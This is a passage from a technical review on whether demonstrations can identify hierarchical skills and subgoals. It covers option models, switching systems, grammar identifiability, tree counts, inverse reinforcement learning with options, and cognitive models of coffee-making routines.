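In that example, four states lie in a row and the expert has two options, one for heading to each end. A move to the right leads to a random state among the current one and those to its right, and moves to the left work the same way. Three numbers describe the expert:

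- the probability of choosing the option for the nearer end is 0.6;
- the probability that an option moves in its own direction is 0.7;
- the probability that an option ends at its own end of the row is 0.8, and it ends elsewhere with probability 0.2.

The algorithm ran on 50 recordings at each of three lengths, from 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The average error fell quickly at first, and longer recordings gave smaller errors. After about 300 updates the average rose slightly, because on some recordings the estimates had settled on poor solutions.

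EM's success depends on sharing those three numbers across states. Separate probabilities for every state and option would require 20 numbers. If we ignore the failure mechanism, the expert in the second state switches from the left option to the right one at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and back at 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A learner who knows that both options end there with the same probability can add the rates to get that probability, 0.2, then divide 0.12 by 0.2 to get the probability of choosing the left option, 0.6. Without that knowledge, the probability of choosing the left option could be anything from 0.12 to 0.92. EM can therefore estimate a hierarchy when strong assumptions have already made it identifiable.

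### Newer theorems on switching systems

Later proofs address identifiability itself, in models where a hidden *regime* controls how a continuous quantity, such as the position of a robot arm, changes. A regime can represent an option if each option moves the arm differently.

Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023) proved in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* that the number of regimes and the motion under each are identifiable up to renaming. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and that no two regimes produce the same motion everywhere. They also assumed that the average motion and its spread are *analytic* functions of the current position, which are so smooth that their values in any small region determine their values everywhere. Without such a condition, an observer could swap the names of two regimes in one part of the room and keep them in another.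 If regimes switch with fixed probabilities, those probabilities are identifiable too.

However, options rarely switch with fixed probabilities. Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane (2026) extended the theory to other kinds of noise in *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families*, but still required that regimes not depend on past observations. Their result therefore doesn't cover skills that end because of what has been observed, such as a skill that ends once a door is open.

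*End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to options so far, a theorem that lets the switching probabilities depend on the current position. Suppose a robot can reach the same spot in several ways, each of which makes a different regime the most probable. An observer can then work out how every regime switches at that spot by comparing what the robot does after each arrival. The theorem therefore requires a region where regimes are more likely to continue than to change, and where recent motion can reveal the current regime. The switching probabilities must also be analytic.

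They tested their method on videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with the four diagonal directions as regimes. The program was given the number of regimes and trained on 10,000 videos. On new videos it scored 1.000, the best possible, at identifying the true regimes, and 0.932 at predicting the regimes in the frames that followed. A version whose switching ignored the ball's position scored 0.867 and 0.362 on the same two tasks. A bounce is too abrupt to count as analytic, so the method worked somewhat beyond what the theorem covers. The task was also favourable because a ball's direction is plain from its motion, while two skills may share many of their movements.

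Like Hu and Shum's result, this theorem identifies switching probabilities. If there are three or more options that are all used, and the high-level policy does not depend on which option just ended, the ratio argument can recover the termination probabilities and that policy from the switching probabilities. The argument fails for two options, so even a learner who meets every condition of the theorem will not know how often the demonstrator stopped a skill and then chose it again.

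## How does adding levels of nesting enlarge the set of equivalent explanations?

So far, the options have formed a single layer above the actions. Many methods also allow skills made of other skills, as in the tree description of making tea. Allowing another level adds new explanations of the same recording while keeping all the earlier ones.

### A level that makes no choice

*Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) describes demonstrations with a two-level model, in which a high-level policy chooses among options. We can turn this into a three-level model as follows:

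1. Add an option called "do everything", which can start in any state and never ends.
2. Let it choose among the old options exactly as the old high-level policy did.
3. Add a new top-level policy that picks "do everything" at the start, with probability 1.

Each hidden history of the old model corresponds to exactly one history of the new model, in which "do everything" runs throughout. The two histories have the same probability, because "do everything" is chosen with probability 1 and continues at each step with probability 1. The likelihood of a demonstration is a sum over hidden histories, so the two models assign the same likelihood to every possible demonstration and are observationally equivalent.

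The same construction turns any explanation with *L* levels into an equivalent copy with *L* + 1, and different explanations have different copies. Allowing more levels therefore cannot shrink the set of equivalent explanations. It also cannot lower the best achievable likelihood, so fit alone is never a reason to prefer the shallower model.

A model with room for an idle level also has room for a level that groups actions. If the tea maker always performs the six actions in the same order, the new level can divide them into getting hot water, preparing the cup and brewing, and move from one group to the next with probability 1. The likelihood is still unchanged, but the explanation now includes a new claim about when the tea maker completed a subgoal.

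We can often remove a level too. Suppose a three-level explanation has two tasks, tea and coffee, with three skills each. A two-level explanation can replace these with six options, such as "prepare the cup for tea" and "prepare the cup for coffee". The two explanations are equivalent if the high-level policy may depend on which option has just ended, because that option identifies the task in progress. Under that assumption, we can't identify the number of levels from demonstrations, since an equivalent explanation may have more levels or fewer.

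### Counting the trees

To see how quickly the possibilities multiply, we can count the trees for a single recording of *n* actions. We keep the actions in order and require every group to have at least two members. For four actions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, there are eleven trees:

- with no groups: a b c d
- with one layer of groups: (a b) c d, a (b c) d, a b (c d), (a b c) d, a (b c d), (a b) (c d)
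- with two layers: ((a b) c) d, (a (b c)) d, a ((b c) d), a (b (c d))

If the recording always shows the same four actions, each of the eleven trees can act as a fixed script that produces them with probability 1, so they all fit equally well.

We can check the total by counting the trees according to how they first divide the recording. Dividing it into four single actions gives one tree. A pair and two single actions can come in three orders, which gives three trees, and two pairs give one. A group of three and a single action can come in two orders, and the group of three has three possible trees, which gives six. The total is 1 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 11.

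Repeating this calculation for longer recordings gives the *Schröder–Hipparchus numbers*, which begin 1, 1, 3, 11, 45, 197. The tenth, 103,049, is the number of ways to bracket ten items. According to Plutarch, the Greek astronomer Hipparchus gave the same figure for the number of compound statements that can be made from ten simple ones, but no one noticed the match until 1994.

There are far fewer trees with at most one layer of groups. A sequence of *n* actions has *n* − 1 gaps, and we can cut or not cut at each one, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions. Cutting everywhere and cutting nowhere both give the same plain list, so we subtract one. For ten actions, this gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 trees.

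| Layers of groups allowed | 4 actions | 6 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 31 | 511 |
| 2 | 11 | 117 | 9,097 |
| 3 | 11 | 181 | 36,195 |
| No limit | 11 | 197 | 103,049 |

For long recordings, each extra action roughly doubles the number of possible trees if they can have at most one layer of subgoals, but multiplies it by nearly six if there is no limit on layers.

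The table counts only shapes. It leaves out the names of skills, the rules for ending them and the moments of decision, all of which add alternatives. If we also allow groups with a single member, the number becomes infinite even for one action, because we can write a, (a), ((a)) and so on, where each extra pair of brackets is an idle level.

### The same problem in grammar

This problem has a close parallel in linguistics. A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols or words, regardless of what surrounds it. The rules used to produce a sentence form a tree. A task corresponds to a symbol, an action to a word and a recording to a sentence, and some skill-discovery programs use this correspondence to build grammars from recordings.

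We can write Quine's two ways of dividing the sentence ABC as small grammars. One has the rules S → P c and P → a b, and the other has S → a Q and Q → b c. They are *weakly equivalent* because they generate the same sentences (here, only *a b c*). *Strongly equivalent* grammars also assign the same trees, apart from the names of the symbols, but these two assign different trees.

Clark (2013), in *Learning Trees from Strings*, points out that every non-empty context-free language has infinitely many structurally different grammars. An algorithm that sees only sentences therefore cannot recover the right trees for every context-free grammar. There is also no program that can decide for every pair of grammars whether they generate the same sentences.

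He also shows that an algorithm's answer can depend on the order of its examples. The algorithm learns the language in which some number of *a*s precedes a *c* and the same number of *b*s follows it. It produces a small grammar if the first two examples are *c* and *acb*, but if they are *acb* and *aacbb*, it produces a larger one that gives more trees to the same sentences. Both grammars generate exactly the right language, so no further example would require the algorithm to revise either.

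The parallel between grammars and skills is imperfect because a context-free rule applies regardless of the surrounding symbols, whereas an option's actions can depend on the state. Results about grammars therefore apply most directly to recordings in which the state adds little information, such as repeated tea-making in the same kitchen.

### Which probabilistic grammars can be identified?

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a probability, so a learner can use how often each sentence occurs, not just whether it occurs. Hsu, Kakade and Liang asked in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* (2012) whether these frequencies determine the rule probabilities, given unlimited data.

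Their test picks random parameters and calculates how a small change in each one would affect each sentence's probability. If some combination of changes leaves all of those probabilities the same, infinitely many other parameter settings are equivalent. If no such combination exists, there may still be a finite number of other equivalent settings, but they do not form a continuous range.

General probabilistic grammars failed the test for sentences of three, four and five words, even given the complete distribution of sentences. Hsu and colleagues believe these grammars fail at every length. A restricted grammar, in which each symbol produces its left and right parts independently, passed for sentences of three or more words, given statistics on triples of words. Simpler models that link words directly to one another, without hidden symbols, passed with statistics on pairs.

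Two parts of a task are independent if, once we know the task, knowing how the demonstrator did one part doesn't help us predict how they did the other. The parts aren't independent when someone takes out a mug and later washes that same mug, unless "tea in a mug" and "tea in a glass" count as different tasks.

The passes for three-word sentences assume at least as many words as hidden symbols, but a demonstrator on a grid has only four moves and may have more than four skills. With four hidden symbols and two words, the restricted grammar passed on pair statistics only for sentences of eight words or more. Hsu and colleagues also make every binary tree of a given length equally probable, so their test concerns the probabilities of rules and does not show whether a speaker prefers (a b) c to a (b c).

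They also warn against judging identifiability by counting equations. For two-word sentences, a grammar with two hidden symbols and four words can have 10 unknowns and 16 equations and still not be identifiable, because some equations are redundant.

### Later results and their price

Clark and Fijalkow (2020), in *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs*, found a class of probabilistic grammars whose trees and rule probabilities are identifiable from sentences alone, up to renaming. The grammars have rules with two symbols or one word on the right-hand side, and must meet three main conditions:

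- each symbol has an *anchor*, a word that it can produce directly and that no other symbol can;
- for each rule, some sentence uses that rule at the same point in every possible tree;
- adding any new rule of the permitted form would let the grammar generate new sentences.

The tea maker illustrates why anchors help. Suppose the kitchen has a boiling-water tap, which provides hot water in one action. Some recordings then contain "use the tap" exactly where others contain "fill the kettle, switch it on". This substitution suggests that the two kettle actions form a unit.

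This result is compatible with the negative one. Hsu and colleagues considered grammars in which every possible rule can have a positive probability. An anchor requires many rules to have a probability of exactly zero, which would almost never happen in a grammar with randomly drawn probabilities.

Clark and Fijalkow tested a practical version of their algorithm on artificial grammars with 10 symbols and 1,000 words, using a million sentences from each. These grammars were only approximately anchored, so other equivalent grammars existed, but their probabilities were similar. The algorithm recovered the trees less accurately as the grammars became more ambiguous. In the most ambiguous setting, both the algorithm and a comparison method trained on the true trees performed close to random guessing.

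In speech addressed to a child, noun phrases had a good anchor in "he", which was always a noun phrase on its own. The best candidate for prepositional phrases was "for", which stood alone as a phrase only 13 per cent of the time, and full clauses had no usable anchor. High-level tasks may also lack good anchors, because a large task can rarely be done in a single action.

*Beyond Chomsky normal form* (Clark, 2021) extends the theorem to allow groups of more than two and chains of single symbols. This brings back the choice between flat and nested versions of the same task. Suppose A can become B C, and C always becomes D E. If the grammar also lets A become B D E directly, the speaker could use the direct rule 10 or 90 per cent of the time and produce the same sentences with the same frequencies. The extended theorem excludes the direct rule as redundant and so gives a unique answer, but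 preferring the nested version to the flat one is a convention.

The question does not arise in other theorems because they fix the shape of the tree. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) proves that an algorithm can recover hidden symbols level by level in a random grammar where every symbol has the same number of parts and each sequence of parts belongs to only one symbol. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) notes that learning such a grammar is easy if the learner can see the intermediate symbols and the rules are unambiguous. *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (2020) uses sentences whose brackets already show the tree.

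Theorems about other deep models also exclude idle levels. Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, study layers of hidden yes-or-no variables above a fixed set of observations. Their main condition requires each hidden variable to have at least three "pure" children, which are variables in the layer below with no other parent. A variable that only passes on the value of one other variable fails this condition. The condition also limits depth, because each layer can be at most a third the size of the one below. With 27 observed variables, there can be at most three hidden layers, of 9, 3 and 1 variables. Lee and Gu also assume that the size of each layer is known.

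Data requirements can grow with depth too. In *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) model continuous quantities that change over time. They use 2*L* + 1 adjacent observations to identify *L* hidden layers, which they argue is the minimum. That means three observations for one layer and seven for three layers.

### Why a large count can mean little uncertainty

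How uncertain an observer should be depends on the prior probabilities of the equivalent trees as well as their number. An observer who considers all 103,049 trees for ten actions equally probable has about 16.7 bits of uncertainty. One who gives a single tree 90 per cent of the probability and divides the rest equally among the others has about 2.1 bits, roughly the same as for four equally probable trees. Because all the trees fit the recording equally well, the second observer's greater confidence comes entirely from the prior.

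Knowing the demonstrator's repertoire can rule out even more trees. If we know that the tea maker's only skills are getting hot water, preparing the cup and brewing, and that the tea maker always uses them, only one of the 197 trees for six actions remains.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart studied this effect in random grammars where each symbol produces two or three others (*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, 2026). The number of possible tree shapes grows exponentially with sentence length. But whether a typical sentence is compatible with several top-level symbols depends on how many of the possible rules the grammar contains. With few rules, most tree shapes do not fit the sentence.

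The rules also recur across sentences, which helps a learner find them. Parley and colleagues' algorithm groups neighbouring words by their correlation with the top-level symbol, infers one level of rules, and then repeats the process one level up. The number of examples it needs grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, and neural networks trained on the same task needed about as many as predicted. However, the training data labelled every sentence with its top-level symbol, which is like labelling each recording with its task. All branches of a tree also had the same depth.

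### When reuse narrows the choice

These findings suggest an objection to the claim that depth increases ambiguity. A hierarchy that must use the same skills in many tasks may be able to vary less than a collection of separate flat explanations.

Suppose that in one recording the tea maker fills the kettle (*a*), switches it on (*b*), takes a cup (*c*) and puts in a bag (*d*). In another, the tea maker prepares the cup first, so the order is *c d a b*. Each recording has eleven possible trees when explained separately, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. If every group must appear in both recordings, only (a b) and (c d) qualify. If we also group each pair either in both recordings or in neither, four explanations remain, and nothing in the recordings distinguishes them.

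An explanation that reuses a skill can also make a prediction that data might contradict. Suppose the demonstrator makes several drinks, ten times each, and takes a mug seven times out of ten for every drink. One explanation has a shared skill for fetching a cup, with a single probability of taking a mug, and the other has a separate probability for each drink. If we start by treating all values of these probabilities as equally likely, the data favour neither explanation with one drink. They favour the shared skill by about 2 to 1 with two drinks and by about 5,400 to 1 with ten. But if the demonstrator took a mug seven times out of ten for tea and three out of ten for coffee, the data would favour separate probabilities by about 2 to 1.

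Hsu and colleagues describe a related benefit for grammars. The equations for sentences of different lengths share many unknowns, so combining the equations constrains those unknowns more than treating each length separately.

Yet reuse does not rule out equivalent explanations. Ten separate skills that each take a mug with probability 0.7 predict the same behaviour as one shared skill with that probability. The shared skill is better supported only because it would be a coincidence for ten separate skills to have equal probabilities. Equal probabilities are also not evidence of nesting, since a flat policy that treats every drink alike would produce them too.

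Extra depth should therefore increase ambiguity most when the recordings show one task in a fixed order and each level can have its own skills. Reuse should matter more when a small set of skills must account for many tasks and the same skills appear in different orders and surroundings. Both effects can occur in the same hierarchy. For example, fetching a cup may be part of dozens of recorded tasks, while the top-level grouping may appear in only one, so the lower levels are likely to be easier to identify than the upper ones.

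## Can demonstrations show that there were any subgoals at all?

So far we have mostly assumed that the demonstrator had subgoals and asked which ones. A shortest path is no evidence of subgoals, because a demonstrator without any would take it too. A detour looks like better evidence because it takes extra effort, and human observers often take one as a sign of a subgoal, but other explanations also fit.

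### Four explanations of a detour

Suppose two corridors lead from S to G. The short one has a single cell, D, and the long one has three, U, X and V. Each step costs 2, so S-D-G costs 4 and S-U-X-V-G costs 8. The demonstrator takes the long corridor, which means two extra steps and an extra cost of 4. This could have happened for several reasons:

- X was a subgoal, so the demonstrator took the shortest route to X and then the shortest route to G.
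- X paid a one-time reward of at least 4, which made up for the extra cost.
- D was off limits, so the long corridor was the only way to G, and X happened to be on it.
- The demonstrator planned badly and should have gone through D.

A demonstrator who plans perfectly always takes the long corridor, whether the reason is a subgoal at X, a reward above 4 or a ban on D. (With a reward of exactly 4, the two routes are equally good.) The three explanations therefore fit the recording equally well, however often we repeat it. We also can't tell how large the reward is, because rewards of 5 and 500 produce the same path.

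Whether bad planning can explain the detour depends on the kind of mistake. A demonstrator who follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and has no reason to visit X takes the recorded path on only about 0.9 per cent of crossings. The probability of taking it twice in a row is about 1 in 13,000, so repetition soon rules out random slips. But a demonstrator who wrongly believes that D is blocked takes the long corridor every time, just like one for whom D really is off limits.

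### Why the reward needs memory

Suppose the demonstrator received a reward *r* on every visit to X. The detour adds two steps, each with a penalty of 2, so it would be worthwhile only if *r* were at least 4. But stepping from X back to U and returning also takes two steps and gives *r* again. If *r* were more than 4, the demonstrator would do better to repeat this forever and never reach G. Only a reward of exactly 4 fits, and then the demonstrator has no reason to prefer the recorded path to the alternatives. Discounting doesn't help, because it changes both thresholds by the same amount. If the demonstrator can also wait at X, with the usual penalty of 2 per step, and collect the reward each time, no value of *r* fits, because any reward above 2 makes waiting worthwhile.

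X must therefore give its reward only once, and the demonstrator's best move depends on whether X has already done so. The state must include this fact as well as the demonstrator's position. A subgoal also requires memory, to record which subgoal is in progress. Neither a ban on D nor a penalty of more than 4 for entering D requires memory. An observer who prefers explanations without memory would conclude that the demonstrator was avoiding D, even if X was a subgoal.

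A detour into a dead end is more informative. Suppose S-D-G is the only corridor, X is a side room off D, and the recording is S-D-X-D-G. The demonstrator leaves D for X the first time and for G the second time, so neither a ban nor a fixed rule that depends only on the current cell can explain the path. A random rule that chooses X with probability *q* on each visit to D could explain it, but would produce this path with probability at most *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1/4. The probability of ten such recordings in a row would be less than one in a million.

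Demonstrations can therefore show that the demonstrator's choices depend on the past. But they don't show that X was a subgoal, since X may have given a one-time reward, or the demonstrator may always look for the exit in the side room first.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The demonstrator with a false belief about D is an example of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

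They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the world works, so further observation of behaviour cannot help. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. Three compatible pairs are especially simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
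- The person gets −1 for each action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each pair reproduces the detour through X without treating X or G as a destination. Any explanation can also be reversed. If we change the sign of every reward and use a planner that flips the signs back before planning as the old one did, the behavior stays the same. Someone who wants to reach X and G and plans well therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid both and plans as badly as possible.

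### Why simplicity does not settle it

A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has two steps:

1. Given any compatible pair, a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
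2. Given the policy, a short program can build any of the three pairs above. These pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them close to the simplest possible.

The reversed version of an explanation is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. This assumes a programming language in which these operations are short to write. If someone designed a language that gave the true explanation a one-symbol name, that explanation would be the simplest, but only because the designer already knew which one was true.

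Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, because people's biases take a lot of information to describe. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of each effect. The case against simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture, since an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple, which already leaves the person's aims open.

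They also consider several ways around the result. One is to count a program's running time as well as its length. This doesn't penalise the planner that ignores rewards, which takes no longer than the policy itself, though it might penalise the planner that picks the highest immediate reward, which has to consult the policy once for every possible action. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each of the three pairs has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but other degenerate pairs remain, such as one that ignores rewards in some states and maximises immediate reward in the rest.

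Looking inside the demonstrator is more promising. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob, and she could be running either of two programs. One estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are good, because she wants the money. The other estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are poor, because she wants Bob to win. The two programs can make the same choice, but their code reveals different aims. This works only if we know what the variables in the code stand for, and we don't have that information for a human brain.

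People often judge each other's wishes correctly, which is the most obvious objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they plan, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Their result applies to an observer who allows for every possible planner, and few practical methods do this. But when a method rules out most planners in advance, its conclusions about the demonstrator's aims depend partly on that choice.

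### What carries over to hierarchical planners

A planner that works through subgoals or options is still a rule that turns a reward into a policy, so the result covers it. This holds even if the planner uses memory, because the state can include the whole history. So any behaviour that comes from a hierarchy is also compatible with a planner that has no aims.

Simplicity may still provide some evidence about how behaviour divides into parts, but not about whether those parts have objectives. If a tea maker fetches a cup in the same way for dozens of drinks, the shortest program for this behaviour would probably contain a subroutine for fetching a cup. But a planner that ignores rewards could contain the same subroutine, so its presence would not imply that the tea maker *wants* a cup, or that the subroutine ends because the tea maker has one. The evidence about parts is also limited, because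 people need not organise their behaviour in the most compact way.

### A taxi driver with familiar routes

If we do assume a particular kind of planner, allowing for options can change what we infer about preferences. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan give the example of someone who takes a taxi across town when borrowing a friend's bicycle would have been faster. An observer who assumes the person considered every possible plan may conclude that they like sitting in taxis. But perhaps they chose between a few familiar options that didn't include cycling.

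Cundy and Filan tested this idea on a simulated taxi driver who picks up and delivers passengers on a 5 by 5 grid. Each move normally carries a penalty of 1, but up to five cells carry no penalty to enter, and the observer has to work out which. The driver can use options such as driving to a cell next to a landmark, which are useful but not always optimal. For example, a driver who knows the way to work may go there and then double back to a passenger's destination next door. An observer who ignores options has to attribute such detours to random mistakes or to the locations of the penalty-free cells.

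The two observers saw five trips. One observer assumed a flat softmax planner. The other assumed a softmax planner with up to three options, but did not know which options, so it considered all 697 sets of up to three destinations from 16 possibilities. When both used the correct β, the observer who allowed for options gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, and the flat observer gave it less than 0.03. In a version where the options were known, additional trips made the flat observer more confident that the true reward was wrong.

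The simulated driver planned with options, so the experiment shows that an observer does worse by assuming the wrong planner, but it does not establish that an observer could have discovered the right kind of planner from the trips alone, without a restricted list of candidates.

Cundy and Filan also used data from Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. In their model, players could use options for reaching the most frequently visited articles, such as "United States" and "Europe". From the start of each game, they used the model to choose between the player's true target and a random article the same number of clicks away. Guessing would be right half the time. A flat planner was right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the planner with options 66 per cent.

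The options improved the fit on the training games by halving the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is like raising the probability of a typical game from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The best fit used about 150 options, and Cundy and Filan suggest that a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

This is evidence against one flat planner, which treats every article as equally familiar. They didn't test a flat planner that was better at reaching popular articles or that favored clicking on them, and it might have done as well. They chose the options from a list of popular articles, so 150 is the best setting for their model, not a count of any player's subgoals.

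### Making coffee without a hierarchy

Psychologists have had a similar argument about whether people's everyday routines involve subgoals at all. *Everyday robotic action* points out that an action can be described as a hierarchy even if the system producing it has no separate levels. Many psychological models do include separate levels. A model of coffee making may contain stored routines, called *schemas*, for the whole task, for subtasks such as adding sugar, and for actions such as stirring.

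In 2004, Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, proposed an alternative based on a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity at each step feeds into the next and so gives it a memory. They did not assign any of its 50 internal units to a task or subtask. Its inputs described the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and its output was the next action. They trained it to reproduce four 37-step versions of making coffee and two 20-step versions of making tea, and also trained it on 267 single-step examples of actions that made sense in a given situation. In effect, the network learned by imitation from six demonstrations without subtask labels.

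In 300 test runs, the network always produced one of the six sequences without error. It added sugar in the same way for tea and for coffee, but its internal activity differed slightly between the two, which allowed it to keep track of which drink it was making.

Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the internal activity to imitate distraction. With a little noise, the network made most of its errors between subtasks, repeating or skipping a whole subtask, such as adding sugar. People's absent-minded slips follow the same pattern. The network also sometimes put cream in tea, although only the coffee routine included cream. The odds of this error were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. People also tend to slip from a rarer task into a more common one.

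With more noise, the network's behaviour became fragmented, like that of some patients with brain damage. Omissions also made up a growing share of its errors, as they do in more severely affected patients. But omissions were 77 per cent of the network's errors at one fairly high noise level, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of patients' errors across several studies.

The network also led to the new prediction that a distraction in the middle of a subtask should cause more errors than one near its end. While the network is adding cream, for instance, its internal activity is similar whether or not it has already added sugar, so noise can easily turn one pattern of activity into the other. The error appears only when the subtask ends and the network must choose what to do next. Botvinick and Bylsma found the same effect when they interrupted people who were making coffee.

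Errors at the boundaries between subtasks in a demonstration are therefore weak evidence for separately stored subgoals. The network makes such errors because similar situations call for different actions at those points.

Botvinick and Plaut had two further objections to schema hierarchies. First, existing models that learn schemas must be given the start and end of each sequence in advance, but people may need to know the sequences before they can find those boundaries. Second, it is unclear how a hierarchy should represent routines that vary with context. If a waiter adds no sugar for one customer, one spoonful for another and two for a third, the hierarchy could have one schema for adding sugar or several. Their network learned all three versions and used similar internal activity for the steps they shared.

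### The case for explicit goals

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, argued that schemas and goals help to cause behaviour. They compared the network with their own hierarchical model and concluded that explicit schemas and goals are necessary. An earlier version of their model, published in 2000, had reproduced many kinds of slips and patients' errors. Botvinick and Plaut acknowledged this but noted that the model needed one kind of disturbance to produce omissions and another to produce repetitions. It also failed to reproduce the higher share of omissions seen in more severe cases.

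Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken several superficial details of the network for basic faults in the theory. Cooper and Shallice (2006) maintained their position in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*.

They agreed about what the network could do. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that Cooper and Shallice's independent version of the network reproduced the original's main results. It then describes 12 copies, trained from different random starting points, that all learned the six sequences. So two very different mechanisms can produce the same routines and many of the same errors.

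### What would separate the two accounts

One possible test is to introduce an unexpected change. Suppose someone making coffee is told halfway through that the cup already contains sugar. A person with an explicit goal of sweetening the coffee can recognise that the goal is met and skip adding sugar, while a person following a learned routine may add it anyway. A network could also learn to respond to such messages, so the most informative changes would be ones the demonstrator had never practised.

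Another test is whether people select several actions as a unit, or chunk. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, used a task with two successive choices. If people select habitual sequences as wholes, a habitual first choice should lead to a habitual second one. Dezfouli and Balleine report evidence for this kind of hierarchy, but a chunk of habitual actions need not have its own goal.

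People may also represent a whole task without specifying its steps. *We do as we construe* reports signs of hierarchical control in tasks where the higher level did not determine the next steps. Such a representation fits neither a fixed tree of schemas nor the claim that there is no hierarchy.

Recordings of brain activity might help show whether there were subgoals, but a network without built-in levels can develop an organised plan through training. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A neural circuit algorithm for action grammar*, trained a recurrent network to draw one shape a given number of times and then another shape a given number of times. Before the network started drawing, its activity moved to a state that encoded the two numbers separately. The network could also produce longer sequences than those used in training. Liu and colleagues describe this as a neural implementation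 of a symbolic algorithm. Finding a recurrent network in the brain would therefore not rule out explicit plans.

Whether someone uses subgoals may also change with practice. In *The Goal Circuit Model*, Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013) combine deliberate control with learned routines and responses to nearby objects, and note that learning appears to reduce the need for deliberate control. If so, someone learning to make coffee might follow a series of subgoals and later perform the same actions without them.

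## Do learning systems recover different decompositions from the same demonstrations?

The ties described so far follow from the definitions, so they exist even if no learning program encounters them. In practice, different methods often divide the same recordings differently, and so can one method with different settings or a different random start. It is harder to tell how much of this variation comes from ties and how much from programs failing to find the best explanation.

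### Coloured frames

The clearest early evidence comes from *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). It builds on VTA, a method from *Variational Temporal Abstraction* (2019) that divides a sequence into non-overlapping segments and gives each one a hidden descriptor. Training VTA raises a lower bound on the likelihood. The 2022 paper's method, LOVE, uses the same bound but adds an assumption by also penalising long descriptions of the data.

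Their first test used short videos built from three patterns: three yellow frames, three blue frames and three green frames. Each video contained six patterns, chosen independently with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The programs received the frames without markers for the boundaries between patterns.

Three scores measure how well a program recovers boundaries. *Precision* is the share of its boundaries that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct boundaries that it finds. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, where 1 is perfect. Over five runs, VTA had an average F1 of 0.82 and LOVE had 0.91. The average bounds, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, were 2868 for VTA and 2838 for LOVE.

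It is easy to construct two explanations that give every one of these videos the same probability. One has three descriptors, one for each colour, and a boundary every three frames. The other has nine descriptors, one for each ordered pair of colours, and a boundary every six frames. The probabilities match if the second explanation picks each pair with the product of its two colours' probabilities, such as 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for "yellow then blue". The programs had ten descriptors available, enough for either explanation. VTA's stretches sometimes spanned several patterns and sometimes ended partway through one.

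The measured bounds are close, but they do not establish that the models fit the data equally well. The absolute difference between log likelihoods determines the likelihood ratio, so if these figures are natural logarithms for one video, a gap of 30 means a ratio of about ten trillion. But the gap is smaller than the spread of 43 across VTA's runs, so it may be due to chance in training. A bound can also be further from the true likelihood for one model than for another.

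In a second set of videos, the colour of some patterns depended on the previous pattern. The bounds were closer, at 2832 for VTA and 2827 for LOVE, and the F1 scores were 0.83 and 0.90 respectively. VTA's F1 had a spread of 0.19 across runs, while its bound had a spread of only 7.7, so VTA runs on the same videos reached similar bounds with quite different boundaries.

### Skills that last one action

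Jiang and colleagues then used a 10 by 10 grid with walls and six objects, in which an agent had to pick up three objects in a given order. A search program produced 2,000 demonstrations. The learning programs did not see the instructions. The correct boundaries were the points where the agent had picked up one object and turned to the next.

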